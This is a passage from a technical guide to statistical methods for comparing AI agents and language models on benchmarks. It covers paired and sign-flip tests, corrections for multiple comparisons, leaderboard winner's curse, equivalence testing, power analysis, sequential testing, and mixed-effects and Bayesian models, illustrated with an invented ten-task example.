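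*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided version of this test, which looks only for losses, to check whether a compressed or otherwise optimized language model has become less accurate. On a suite of 25,282 questions, storing part of an 8-billion-parameter model's working memory in a coarser number format lowered its accuracy by 0.79 points (p = 0.00002). Rerunning the original model or moving it to other hardware changed whether its answer was marked correct on 1.3% to 2.8% of the questions, but the changes went in both directions, and the test found no significant loss in any of these variants.

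If two models are equally accurate, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(f/N), where f is the share of questions on which they disagree and N is the number of questions. If both models score about 50% and disagree on 10% of the questions, treating their scores as independent overstates the standard error by a factor of 2.2.

McNemar's test is not suitable for repeated runs. An evaluator could obtain 50 pairs by matching A's first run of each task with B's first run, the second with the second, and so on. For the invented data, b and c would be 11 and 1 (p = 0.006) or 12 and 2 (p = 0.013), depending on how the runs of task 7 were paired. Both p-values are much too small for a claim about other tasks, because the test counts each task five times. The evaluator should instead average each agent's runs within each task and compare the averages with a sign-flip test or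 paired t-test. The sign-flip test is a permutation test, which Kübler and colleagues recommend for all scores that are not simply pass or fail.

Some metrics are not averages of per-task scores. An F-score, for instance, combines counts from the whole benchmark, so averaging F-scores from single tasks gives a different number. For these metrics, Jarmak recommends pairing the two agents' results on each task, then either resampling the pairs or swapping the agents' labels within them, and recalculating the whole metric each time.

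### Tasks on which the agents differ

If the agents' results differ on k tasks, the smallest possible two-sided p-value from the sign-flip test is 2/2^k, which occurs when the same agent leads on all k tasks.

| Tasks with different results | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.002 |

The invented agents differ on five tasks, so this test could not have reached p = 0.05 even if A had led on all five. More runs would help only by revealing small differences on tasks where the agents now look tied. A single run of each task would do worse, because the agents would differ on only two or three tasks on average.

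The t-test has no such floor, but its p-value can be too low in the same situation. Suppose A and B each attempt ten tasks once. If A solves five that B fails and they tie on the rest, the t-test gives p = 0.015 and the exact test gives 0.0625. The t-test relies on a normal approximation, which isn't justified for ten values of 0 or 1. Bootstrap tests on few observations have a similar weakness. Jarmak cites a reinforcement-learning study in which bootstrap tests with fewer than ten runs had a false-positive rate of about 10% instead of the intended 5%.

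Kübler and colleagues suggest removing tasks on which the results are unlikely to differ, since these take compute but add little evidence. They ran a model ten times on a test of 12,032 questions and dropped those it always answered correctly or always answered wrongly. This removed almost half of the questions but kept 86% of the model's disagreements with one compressed version of itself and 89% with another.

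That works because a compressed model closely resembles the original. It would be risky for comparing different agents. Filtering the ten invented tasks by agent B's consistency would remove task 6, which B always fails and A solves four times out of five. That task accounts for 8 of the 20 points in A's lead. Filtering also changes the average score, so it is better for testing whether there is a difference than for estimating its size.

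### Several agents at once

J agents form J(J − 1)/2 pairs to compare. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared eight models, which makes 28 pairs, and the 11 agents in *DeltaScience* make 55. If eight agents were equally good and an evaluator tested every pair at the 5% level, the tests would produce 1.4 false positives on average.

Holm's correction keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, however the tests depend on one another. The evaluator sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/M, the next with 0.05/(M − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. The tests before that point are significant.

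A more lenient approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the differences declared significant. In the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the threshold for the i-th smallest of M p-values is 0.05 × i/M. The evaluator finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold, then declares that difference and every difference with a smaller p-value significant. The table applies both methods to invented p-values for the six pairs among four agents.

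| p-value | Holm threshold | Significant (Holm) | False discovery threshold | Significant (false discovery rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0083 | Yes | 0.0083 | Yes |
| 0.009 | 0.0100 | Yes | 0.0167 | Yes |
| 0.012 | 0.0125 | Yes | 0.0250 | Yes |
| 0.030 | 0.0167 | No | 0.0333 | Yes |
| 0.040 | 0.0250 | No | 0.0417 | Yes |
| 0.200 | 0.0500 | No | 0.0500 | No |

Holm's correction is suited to claiming that one particular agent beats another. Controlling the false discovery rate is suited to a first screening, where a few false leads are acceptable. The standard guarantee on that rate assumes that the tests are independent or positively related, which may not be true when comparisons share agents.

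Corrections can make statistical significance impossible to reach on a small benchmark. With 28 pairs of agents, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0018. The sign-flip test can produce a p-value that small only if the two agents differ on at least 11 tasks, so no result on a ten-task benchmark could pass. An evaluator can reduce the number of comparisons by choosing them in advance, for example by testing seven new agents only against the current one. Instead of correcting, an evaluator can also use a hierarchical model, which pulls the agents' estimates towards each other.

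The same problem arises when two agents are compared on several benchmarks. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine the results into one test. The first pools all questions, the second uses only the benchmark with the most striking loss and corrects for having picked it, and the third combines the separate p-values with Fisher's method. In their simulations, pooling worked best when a loss affected all benchmarks, and the second test worked best when it affected only one. Running all three and reporting any p-value below 0.05 can raise the false-positive rate to as much as 15%, although the actual rate was usually lower because the tests are correlated.

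### Ranks and the best of many scores

Choosing the highest score from a list favours luck as well as ability, so the winner's score is too high on average, an effect called the winner's curse. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of a prompt, none of which changes agent B's ability, and runs each version once on the ten tasks. The score from a single run has a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, and the highest of ten such scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best version will therefore score about 61% on average, an apparent gain of 15 points over B's 46%.

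New runs of the chosen version on the same ten tasks give an unbiased estimate of its benchmark accuracy. To estimate its generalized accuracy, the developer needs tasks that weren't used to choose it, since a version can score highest because it happens to suit those ten.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) use a modified bootstrap to estimate how much public leaderboards inflate the winner's score. They draw fewer tasks (m) than the benchmark has (N), such as 268 of 500, rank all agents on that sample and record how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They average this excess over thousands of samples and multiply the average by √(m/N), because the full benchmark is less noisy than the samples. The usual bootstrap, which draws N tasks, can fail when agents are tied or nearly tied, because tiny changes then reorder the ranking.

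Two of the 173 agents on SWE-bench Verified shared the lead at 79.2%, and the estimated inflation of their score was 0.9 points. On the airline part of Tau2, a customer-service benchmark with 50 tasks and seven models, the correction lowered the top score from 69.0% to 65.9%. To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. The winner's score was inflated by an average of 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 after.

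The same samples show how uncertain the ranks are. The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified each came first in about 30% of the samples, and the third-place agent came first in 26%. Their 80% rank intervals run from first to sixth. Xu and colleagues put agents in the same tier when all their rank intervals share at least one position, which gives a top tier of 13 agents. With 99% intervals the tier grows to 29, so its size depends partly on the choice of interval level.

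In 2025, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues advise developers to claim a new record only if the lead exceeds the estimated inflation. This test is lenient, because the inflation is an average bias, not a margin of error. By Wang's rule of thumb, a 1-point lead on this benchmark would be only about half a standard error.

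### A non-significant result is not a tie

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a high p-value can mean either that two agents are about equally good or that the evaluation was too small to tell. The paired t-test on A's lead gave p = 0.11, but the interval from −5 to 45 points includes leads that would matter to almost any user, so it would be a mistake to call the agents equal.

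An equivalence test requires evidence before concluding that the agents are alike. No test can prove that a difference is exactly zero, so the evaluator first states a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of a 100-millimetre scale for back pain, where the margin is 9 millimetres because patients say they feel slightly better after a change of that size. A company choosing between agents might set the margin at the smallest difference in success rate that would justify paying for the more expensive one.

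The standard procedure for showing equivalence is two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that A leads by at least the margin, and the other tests the hypothesis that B does. If both hypotheses are rejected at the 5% level, the agents can be declared equivalent within the margin. Both are rejected exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

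The 90% interval for A's lead runs from about 0 to 40 points, so a claim of equivalence within 10 points fails. The claim would fail even if the observed lead were zero, because the same standard error would give an interval of −20 to 20 points.

A difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, set an equivalence margin of 10 points and found that 12 models performed equivalently in the two languages after Holm's correction. McNemar's test still found significant differences for four of them, none larger than 4.8 points.

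Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the margin before seeing the data. Otherwise an evaluator can report the smallest margin that the results satisfy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports margins of this kind but describes them as bounds on effect size, not as evidence of equivalence. *Response drift* set its margin at 5 points in advance and also reported results for 3 and 7 points, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the margin.

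Developers rarely meet this standard when they announce that a compressed model is as good as the original. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 such claims and found none that had stated a numerical margin in advance. It also looked at 1,707 published comparisons between a model and its compressed version. The two had the same accuracy in 145 of these comparisons, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right.

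Equivalence tests need a lot of data. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics problems but disagreed on 17.7% of them. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points with 80% power would take 2,730 problems. But that many problems would give only about 60% power, even if the versions are truly equal, because both one-sided tests have to succeed. Reaching 80% would take about 3,800. For agents with the same variances as in the invented example, a margin of 10 points would require about 107 tasks with five runs each.

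### How many tasks and runs

Evaluators can calculate the size of an evaluation in advance from the difference they want to detect. For a paired comparison with 80% power at the 5% level, Miller's formula is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/m + σ_B²/m)/δ²

where δ is the true difference, m is the number of runs per task, σ_A² and σ_B² are the run variances, and ω² is the variance of A's true lead from task to task. In the example, the run variances are 0.04 and 0.09. The observed leads have a variance of 0.124, of which randomness in the runs contributes (0.04 + 0.09)/5 = 0.026, so ω² is 0.098. The table gives the number of tasks needed.

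| Runs per task | 20-point lead | 10-point lead | 5-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 180 | 718 |
| 2 | 33 | 129 | 514 |
| 5 | 25 | 98 | 391 |
| 10 | 22 | 88 | 350 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 78 | 310 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of tasks needed. Ten tasks are too few to detect a 20-point lead, however many times each task is run. These task counts are for generalized accuracy, whereas Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the number of full passes needed on a fixed benchmark.

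The best balance depends on costs. A single run on each of 45 tasks takes 45 runs per agent, while five runs on each of 25 tasks take 125. If suitable tasks already exist, the first design is cheaper. If someone has to write them, the total cost is lowest when

m = √((σ_A² + σ_B²)/ω² × cost of a task/cost of running both agents on it once)

If a task costs ten times as much to write as to run once with both agents, this gives about four runs per task.

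All of these figures use variances estimated from only ten tasks. If the leads were normally distributed, a 95% interval for the true variance would run from about half the estimate to more than three times it, so the requirement of 25 tasks could be anywhere from 12 to about 80. Using the t-distribution in the formula instead of the normal distribution adds about two tasks. Because a pilot study can't give a precise target, it makes sense to plan for considerably more tasks than the formula gives.

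When the number of tasks is already fixed, the formula can be solved for the smallest difference that the evaluation would detect with 80% power, which is about 2.8 standard errors. For the ten tasks this is 31 points. Reporting this figure lets readers see how large a difference a non-significant result could have missed. Planning should use the smallest difference that matters rather than the one just observed because, as Jarmak explains, power calculated from the observed difference mostly restates the p-value.

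Repeated runs can also be of limited help in expensive studies. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) measured the change in score over 27 independent series of scaffold revisions by language models. The changes had a standard deviation of 11.9 points, so the smallest average change the study could detect was 6.4 to 6.7 points. Nine more full passes would have cost about $145,000. If run-to-run noise has a standard deviation of about 4 points, as it did for one scaffold, even unlimited passes would lower the detectable change only to 5.9 points, but if the noise were 8 points, they would lower it to 2.1. Repeating a few settings first to estimate the run-to-run variance can therefore avoid paying for passes that would barely help.

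### Stopping early

Checking results as they arrive and stopping once one agent is clearly ahead raises the false-positive rate of an ordinary test, because each check is another opportunity for luck to produce a significant result. If two agents are equally good and the evaluator checks for p < 0.05 at five evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. With ten checks, it is about 19%. Adding tasks to a finished evaluation because the p-value was 0.07 also raises the false-positive rate.

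The simplest remedy is to plan in advance when to check the results and to use a stricter significance threshold at each check. With five checks, a threshold of 0.01 always keeps the overall false positive rate at or below 5%, and a method from clinical trials allows about 0.016.

Other methods remain valid however often the evaluator checks the results. One treats the evaluation as a series of bets against the hypothesis that A is no better than B on average. The evaluator starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and, after each task, multiplies it by 1 + λd, where d is A's score minus B's and λ is a stake between 0 and 1 chosen before seeing the result. If the hypothesis is true, the money can't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1/20. The evaluator can therefore stop and reject the hypothesis as soon as the money reaches 20 units.

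With λ = 0.5, the five non-zero leads in the example multiply the money by 1.1, 1.4, 1.4, 1.2 and 0.9. The evaluator ends up with 2.3 units, far short of 20. If the same pattern of leads repeated, the money would pass 20 at the 36th task. A one-sided test with a fixed sample would need only about 20 tasks for 80% power, so being able to stop at any time requires more tasks here. A higher stake would make the money grow faster in this example but lose more on any task that B wins.

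Each bet should use independent evidence. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a test of whether models understand financial charts, bets on groups of related results instead of single results. For agents with repeated runs, this means one bet per task, or one per family of related tasks. Testing for a lead in either direction requires a second series of bets on agent B, and each series must reach 40 units to keep the total false-positive rate at 5%.

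The same idea yields a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that have a 95% probability of all containing the true value. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, build one for a single model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions. They run a separate series of bets against each possible accuracy and keep the values for which the money has not reached 20. They also use earlier models' results to pick the most informative question next. On some data sets, choosing questions at random worked better, because the interval narrows more slowly when predictions are poor or selection is very uneven.

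## Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model uses one equation to describe the results for every agent, task and run in an evaluation. Unlike the paired tests, it can handle more than two agents and missing results. It also estimates how much of the variation comes from agents, from tasks and from how well particular agents suit particular tasks.

### The model, term by term

The usual model for pass-or-fail results works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is a success rate. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, 88% has 2 and 95% has 3. Rates below 50% have negative log-odds. Because log-odds have no upper or lower limit, effects can add up without ever predicting a success rate above 100%. The equation is

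log(p_ij/(1 − p_ij)) = μ + a_j + t_i + u_ij

where p_ij is the success rate of agent j on task i. The overall level is μ, and a_j is the agent's effect. The task's effect, t_i, is negative for hard tasks. The agent-by-task interaction, u_ij, is positive when the agent does better on this task than its general ability and the task's difficulty would predict.

Suppose μ is 0, the agent's effect is 1 and the task's effect is −2. Without an interaction, the log-odds are −1 and the agent succeeds 27% of the time. If the agent suits this task and the interaction u_ij is 1.5, the log-odds rise to 0.5 and the success rate to 62%. Each run is then an independent attempt with that success rate. This is a logistic mixed model, a kind of generalized linear mixed model (GLMM).

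### Fixed and random effects

A mixed model has both fixed and random effects. *Fixed or random?* (Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler, 2022) explains that fixed effects make no assumption about how the levels of a variable relate to one another, so each level is estimated separately. Random effects are draws from a common distribution, usually a normal one, whose spread the model estimates. If task is a random effect, this pulls each task's estimate towards the average.

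Comparisons of agents usually treat agent effects as fixed, and task effects and interactions as random. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that evaluators choose models deliberately and don't want to generalize to others, but do want their results to apply to other items they might have drawn. Random task effects therefore suit estimates of generalized accuracy, while fixed task effects suit estimates of benchmark accuracy.

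### Fitting the model to an incomplete table

Maximum likelihood chooses the parameter values that make the observed results most probable. The evaluator never sees the task effects and interactions, so the calculation averages over all the values they could have. For task i, with s_ij successes in m_ij runs, the likelihood is

L_i = ∫ [Π_j Binomial(s_ij; m_ij, p_ij)] × f(t_i, u_i) d(t_i, u_i)

where f is the normal density of the random effects and the product runs over the agents. Multiplying L_i over all tasks gives the full likelihood. The integral has no exact formula, so software calculates it numerically or uses a shortcut such as the Laplace approximation, which replaces the function inside the integral with a bell curve.

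Each cell of the table contributes according to its number of runs, and an empty cell contributes nothing. Suppose an outage erased agent B's runs on tasks 8 and 9 of the invented example. B's raw score would rise from 46% to 57.5%, because it had failed all ten of those runs, and A's lead would shrink from 20 points to 8.5. A mixed model would largely avoid this error, since A's failures on tasks 8 and 9 show that those tasks are hard. But this correction depends on the runs being missing for reasons unrelated to their outcome. If runs are missing because the agent got stuck and timed out, the model's estimate for that agent will still be too high.

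### From log-odds back to success rates

An agent's log-odds on a typical task, μ + a_j, do not translate directly into its average success rate. The conversion is a curve, and the average of a curve is not the curve at the average. The evaluator has to average the success rate over the distribution of tasks. A good approximation is

average success rate ≈ 1/(1 + e^(−x)), with x = (μ + a_j)/√(1 + 0.35 × s²)

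where s² is the combined variance of the task effects and interactions.

Suppose s is 2.57, a realistic figure for agents, and two agents have log-odds of 2 and 1 on a typical task. They succeed on that task 88% and 73% of the time. Averaged over all tasks, their success rates are about 74% and 63%, so the lead falls from 15 points to 11. The odds ratio also shrinks, from 2.7 on any one task to 1.7 for the averages. For this reason, *Increased risk of type I errors for detecting heterogeneity of treatment effects* (Hyun, Idu and colleagues, 2026) does not compare log-odds coefficients across different types of model. Reports should give average success rates, with intervals that also allow for the uncertainty in s.

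### NIST's models of 22 language models

Keller and colleagues used GLMMs to analyze the results of 22 language models on three question benchmarks, treating question difficulties as random effects. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 difficult science questions, BIG-Bench Hard covers many kinds of reasoning, and Global-MMLU Lite tests knowledge in several languages. The table shows how the methods compared on GPQA-Diamond, according to NIST.

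| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average, treating all results as one sample | Much too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| Question averages from repeated runs | Valid and much narrower | Valid and narrower |
| GLMM | Not compared | Narrowest, but with more assumptions |

All the methods gave similar estimates of accuracy. In simulations as well, GLMMs estimated generalized accuracy correctly and with less uncertainty than the methods without a regression model. This result holds when the model's assumptions fit the data.

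Mixed-effects models also separate the variance between questions from the variance between repeated runs of the same question. For example, a set of language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid. The language models answered each penguin question more consistently, but their success varied more from one penguin question to another. An evaluator with a limited budget would therefore gain more from adding questions to the penguin task and from running each question more times on the fallacies task.

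Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models, based on the difficulty estimates. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to these estimates. Questions labelled hard undergraduate, hard graduate and expert level all had a median difficulty near zero, although the undergraduate questions varied the most. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions difficult, or that the labels are inaccurate. Extreme estimates can also point to faulty questions. In an agent benchmark, they could help find tasks with broken tests.

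These are question benchmarks, however, and there is little reason to expect a mixed model to narrow the intervals much with ten or thirty agent tasks. Suppose task effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.4, and the evaluator has enough runs to know the agent's success rate on every task. With many tasks, if the agent solves half of them on average, a model fitted to this agent would give an interval about 5% narrower than one based on the task averages. If the agent solves 79%, the interval would be about 3% narrower. With few tasks, errors in the estimated spread of task effects can easily outweigh such a gain. The better reasons for using a mixed model on agents are that it can handle incomplete tables and shows where the variance comes from.

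### Variance in 29,923 agent runs

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used Bayesian methods to fit logistic mixed models to 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The data cover 1,117 tasks in nine benchmarks, 54 language models (counting each reasoning setting separately) and 13 scaffolds, but most combinations of model and scaffold are missing. The table shows some of the estimated standard deviations in log-odds.

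| Source of variation | Standard deviation | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task within a benchmark | 2.41 | 2.25 to 2.58 |
| Task by scaffold | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Task by language model | 0.88 | 0.75 to 1.01 |
| Scaffold | 0.79 | 0.06 to 1.74 |
| Language model | 0.78 | 0.52 to 1.07 |

Tasks differ far more than agents do. The interactions with task are also at least as large as the overall differences between language models, so which agent does better depends heavily on the task. When two agents have different models and different scaffolds, the two interactions together make one agent's lead over the other vary from task to task with a standard deviation of about 1.9.

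Hardy and colleagues also estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks agents and their underlying language models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete agents but only 0.15 to 0.84 for language models. Even unlimited similar tasks would raise reliability for language models by at most 0.10, because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds. A leaderboard can therefore show that one agent beats another without showing that its language model is better. The high figures for complete agents are less certain than they look, because they treat differences between scaffolds as real differences between agents, and two or three scaffolds are too few to estimate those differences precisely.

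### Leaving out the interaction

Without the interaction, the model assumes that A's lead over B is the same on every task, apart from randomness in the runs. It treats each additional run as new evidence about the lead on all tasks, including those outside the benchmark.

The problem is easy to see in a linear mixed model, which has the same four terms but predicts the success rate instead of the log-odds. For a complete table, this model can be solved by hand. In the invented example, the variance of A's lead across the ten tasks is 0.124. With two agents and five runs per cell, the interaction mean square is 0.124 × 5/2 = 0.311. The mean square for randomness in the runs is 0.065.

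With the interaction, the standard error of A's lead is

√(2 × 0.311/50) = 0.112

which is the result of the paired t-test. Without it, the model pools the two mean squares, weighting them by their degrees of freedom (9 for the interaction and 80 for the runs). The pooled value is 0.090, so the standard error falls to

√(2 × 0.090/50) = 0.060

and the p-value falls from 0.11 to 0.001. If the agents were equally good overall but their leads on single tasks varied this much, the model without the interaction would find a significant difference about 29% of the time. With 20 runs per task, it would do so about 57% of the time.

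Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, found the same pattern in simulated experiments with 24 participants. The experiments tested whether the effect of a condition differed between two groups of people, much as an evaluation might test whether A's lead is larger on coding tasks than on web tasks. Models that left out individual differences in the effect produced false positives in 17% of experiments with four repetitions, 27% with eight and 40% with 16. The rate stayed at about 6% when the model included those differences.

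*FORCE-Bench* (2026), a finance benchmark, compares scaffolds with a linear mixed model that includes an interaction between scaffold and task type. This term allows a scaffold to be better at one type of task than another, but it doesn't cover uneven results among tasks of the same type. If each scaffold runs each task more than once, the model needs a separate term for the interaction between scaffold and individual task, whereas with a single run the residual error already includes it.

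### The Rasch model

The logistic model without the interaction has a long history in educational testing. The Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, gives each person an ability θ_j and each question a difficulty b_i:

log(p_ij/(1 − p_ij)) = θ_j − b_i

For agents, θ_j corresponds to μ + a_j and b_i to −t_i. The model implies that an agent that is better than another on one task is better on every task, by the same amount in log-odds. The lead in percentage points still varies, since a lead of 1 in log-odds raises a success rate from 50% to 73%, but only from 95% to 98%.

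The Rasch model can also compare two agents without estimating the task difficulties. Given the total number of successes on a task, the difficulty cancels out, and the comparison depends only on how those successes are split between the agents. On task 5, for example, six of the ten runs succeeded, five by A and one by B. Tasks 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9 drop out because all ten runs on each task had the same outcome. From the other five tasks, A's estimated lead is 2.4 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.84 and a p-value of 0.004.

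A constant lead of this size would produce a gap of up to 54 points on tasks of medium difficulty and almost none on very easy or very hard ones. It therefore explains much of the unevenness that appeared as an interaction in the linear model. To see how much unevenness remains, the evaluator can let the lead vary from task to task and try different values for its standard deviation. The last column below shows how probable the observed results are under each value, relative to the middle row.

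| Standard deviation of the lead | Estimated lead | Standard error | p-value | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Rasch model) | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 0.14 | 0.93 |

The data fit all three values almost equally well, yet the p-value ranges from 0.004 to 0.14. The evidence for any variation in the lead comes mainly from B's single success on task 10. If that run had failed, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the standard deviation would be zero. The middle row is the most plausible because the large leaderboard gave an estimate of about 1.9, but the ten tasks alone are not enough to show this.

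### What goes wrong with few tasks

An estimated variance of zero, which software reports as a singular fit, is common when there are few groups. The model has to separate real differences between groups from noise, but by chance the observed spread may be no larger than noise alone would produce. A variance cannot be negative, so the estimate is then zero. If the interaction variance is estimated as zero, the model behaves as if the evaluator had left the interaction out.

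Oberpriller and colleagues simulated plant heights on two to eight mountains. When there were few mountains, the models often estimated a variance as zero. These singular fits were more common with ordinary maximum likelihood than with restricted maximum likelihood, which corrects for estimating the fixed effects. When the effect of temperature varied between mountains, singular fits gave false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 1% to 3% for the other fits.

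Variance estimates of zero also occur in larger data sets. When Hardy and colleagues refitted their models by maximum likelihood, the task-by-model variance was zero to three decimal places in five of the nine benchmarks. The Bayesian estimates were all above zero, but this is not by itself evidence of an interaction, since the posterior mean of a variance is always positive. The fit to all nine benchmarks is more informative, because maximum likelihood gave a standard deviation of about 0.24, far below the Bayesian interval of 0.75 to 1.01. The Laplace approximation, which can be inaccurate when each cell has only one or two pass-or-fail results, may explain the gap.

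Tasks that every agent always or never solves provide little information about the agents' abilities. The information from one run is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success (*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, 2026), so a run on a task with a 95% success rate provides about a fifth as much information as one on a task with a 50% success rate. If all runs on a task succeed, the data can't distinguish log-odds of 4 from log-odds of 10. With fixed task effects, the estimate of that task's effect goes to infinity. Random effects keep it finite only because the model assumes that task effects are normally distributed.

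The assumption that task difficulties follow a normal distribution is doubtful for many agent benchmarks, where an agent solves some tasks every time and never solves others. The difficulties then form two clumps, and the estimated average success rate can depend on the assumed shape. Checking the shape is hard because the random effects can't be observed directly, a limitation that *ClusterBootstrap* emphasizes. With ten tasks, only the most extreme departures from the assumed shape would be detectable.

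Standard software often uses the normal distribution to test the agents' effects, so with few tasks the p-value is too small even when the model includes every necessary term.

### Corrections for small samples

The simplest correction is again to use the t-distribution, which *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* advises when there are fewer than about 40 independent observations. The difficulty is choosing the degrees of freedom. *Comparing denominator degrees of freedom approximations for the generalized linear mixed model* (Li and Redden, 2015) compares five methods for doing so. For two agents tested on the same ten tasks, nine degrees of freedom is a sensible choice, as in the paired t-test. More runs per task should not increase that number.

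Hyun and colleagues tested such corrections in simulated medical trials with 12 clinics. They checked whether a treatment worked differently for two groups of patients, when in truth it never did. The differences between the groups varied from clinic to clinic, just as an agent's lead varies from task to task. The table gives the false-positive rates for yes-or-no outcomes, where the target is 5%.

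| Model | Clinics of equal size | Clinics of different sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Without the varying difference | 13.8% | 21.0% |
| With the varying difference | 6.0% | 6.8% |
| With it, but dropped after a singular fit | 9.0% | 14.4% |

Simplifying the model after a singular fit brought back much of the problem. Hyun and colleagues recommend simplifying when the random effects are small, but keeping the interaction is safer with a dozen tasks. Their results are somewhat optimistic because they picked the best-performing correction for each scenario. Oberpriller and colleagues suggest switching to fixed effects after a singular fit. Their advice concerns continuous measurements and does not transfer well to agents, because a cell in which every run succeeds or every run fails has no finite fixed-effect estimate on the log-odds scale. An evaluator can instead run a paired t-test or sign-flip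 test on the task averages.

A parametric bootstrap avoids having to choose the degrees of freedom. To test A's lead, the evaluator:

1. Fits the model with the agents' effects set equal.
2. Draws new task effects, interactions and runs from the fitted model.
3. Fits the full model to the simulated results and records the test statistic.
4. Repeats steps 2 and 3 many times and finds how often the simulated statistic is at least as extreme as the real one.

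This method can create successes on tasks that an agent always failed, unlike bootstraps that resample observed results. But it works only if the fitted variances are roughly right. If the estimated interaction is zero, every simulated data set will lack an interaction too, and the p-value will still be too small.

Weak priors, which favour moderate values without ruling out large ones, deal with the zeros more directly. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations, refitted its logistic models with a normal prior (standard deviation 1.5) for each fixed effect and the positive half of a t-distribution (three degrees of freedom, scale 2.5) for the standard deviation of the random effect. Hardy and colleagues also used this second prior for their standard deviations. Half of its probability lies above 1.9, so it gives substantial weight to large interactions. The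 fitted model averages over many possible standard deviations instead of using a single estimate. For agents A and B, this means averaging over rows like those in the table above. When no row fits the data clearly better than the others, the result depends heavily on the prior.

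## Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical Bayesian model has the same layers as a mixed-effects model, with runs inside tasks and tasks inside a benchmark. It adds a prior distribution for every unknown quantity, including the spread between tasks. The evaluator can use the posterior to calculate agent A's lead on a single task, its average lead, or the probability that A is better.

### Partial pooling

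A's observed lead on task 5 is 80 points, based on five runs by each agent. An evaluator could take that figure at face value and ignore the other nine tasks, or could assume that A's lead is the same 20 points everywhere and ignore what happened on task 5. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two:

estimated lead = average lead + w × (observed lead − average lead)

w = ω²/(ω² + s²)

Here ω² = 0.098 is the variance of A's true lead across tasks, and s² = 0.026 is the variance that randomness in the runs adds to an observed lead. The weight w is therefore 0.79, and the estimate for task 5 is 0.20 + 0.79 × 0.60 = 0.67.

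In Bayesian terms, the other tasks supply the prior. Before seeing the results on task 5, the evaluator expects a lead of about 20 points, with a standard deviation of 31 points (the square root of 0.098). The runs on task 5 then move the estimate most of the way to 80.

| Task | Observed lead (points) | Partially pooled lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 80 | 67 |
| 7 | 40 | 36 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 |
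| 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | −20 | −12 |

If the variances are right, pooling reduces the average squared error of the ten estimates by about a fifth. Fewer runs make the gain larger. With one run per agent, s² would be 0.13 and w would fall to 0.43, so A's estimated lead on a task that A solved and B failed would be 54 points instead of 100.

The formula simplifies by applying the same run variance to every task. Both agents solved tasks 1 to 3 in all five runs, so the 4-point lead it estimates on those tasks comes entirely from the other tasks. A logistic model instead uses each agent's success count on each task. It would estimate a smaller lead on tasks 1 to 3, in percentage points, because success rates near 100% leave little room for a gap.

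### The average lead barely changes

Partial pooling raises some leads and lowers others, but with equal numbers of runs these changes cancel out, so the average of the pooled leads is still 20 points. Its standard error is still 0.112 because the paired comparison already used the same variance, (ω² + s²)/N. A full Bayesian analysis also allows for uncertainty about ω², which, with vague priors, widens the interval to roughly the t-interval of −5 to 45 points.

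To get a narrower interval, an evaluator has to use an informative prior for the average lead. The next table shows how four such priors change the results of the example, assuming for simplicity that the variances are known.

| Prior for A's average lead (points) | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 20 | −2 to 42 | 96% |
| Centred on 0, SD 50 | 19 | −2 to 40 | 96% |
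| Centred on 0, SD 10 | 9 | −6 to 23 | 88% |
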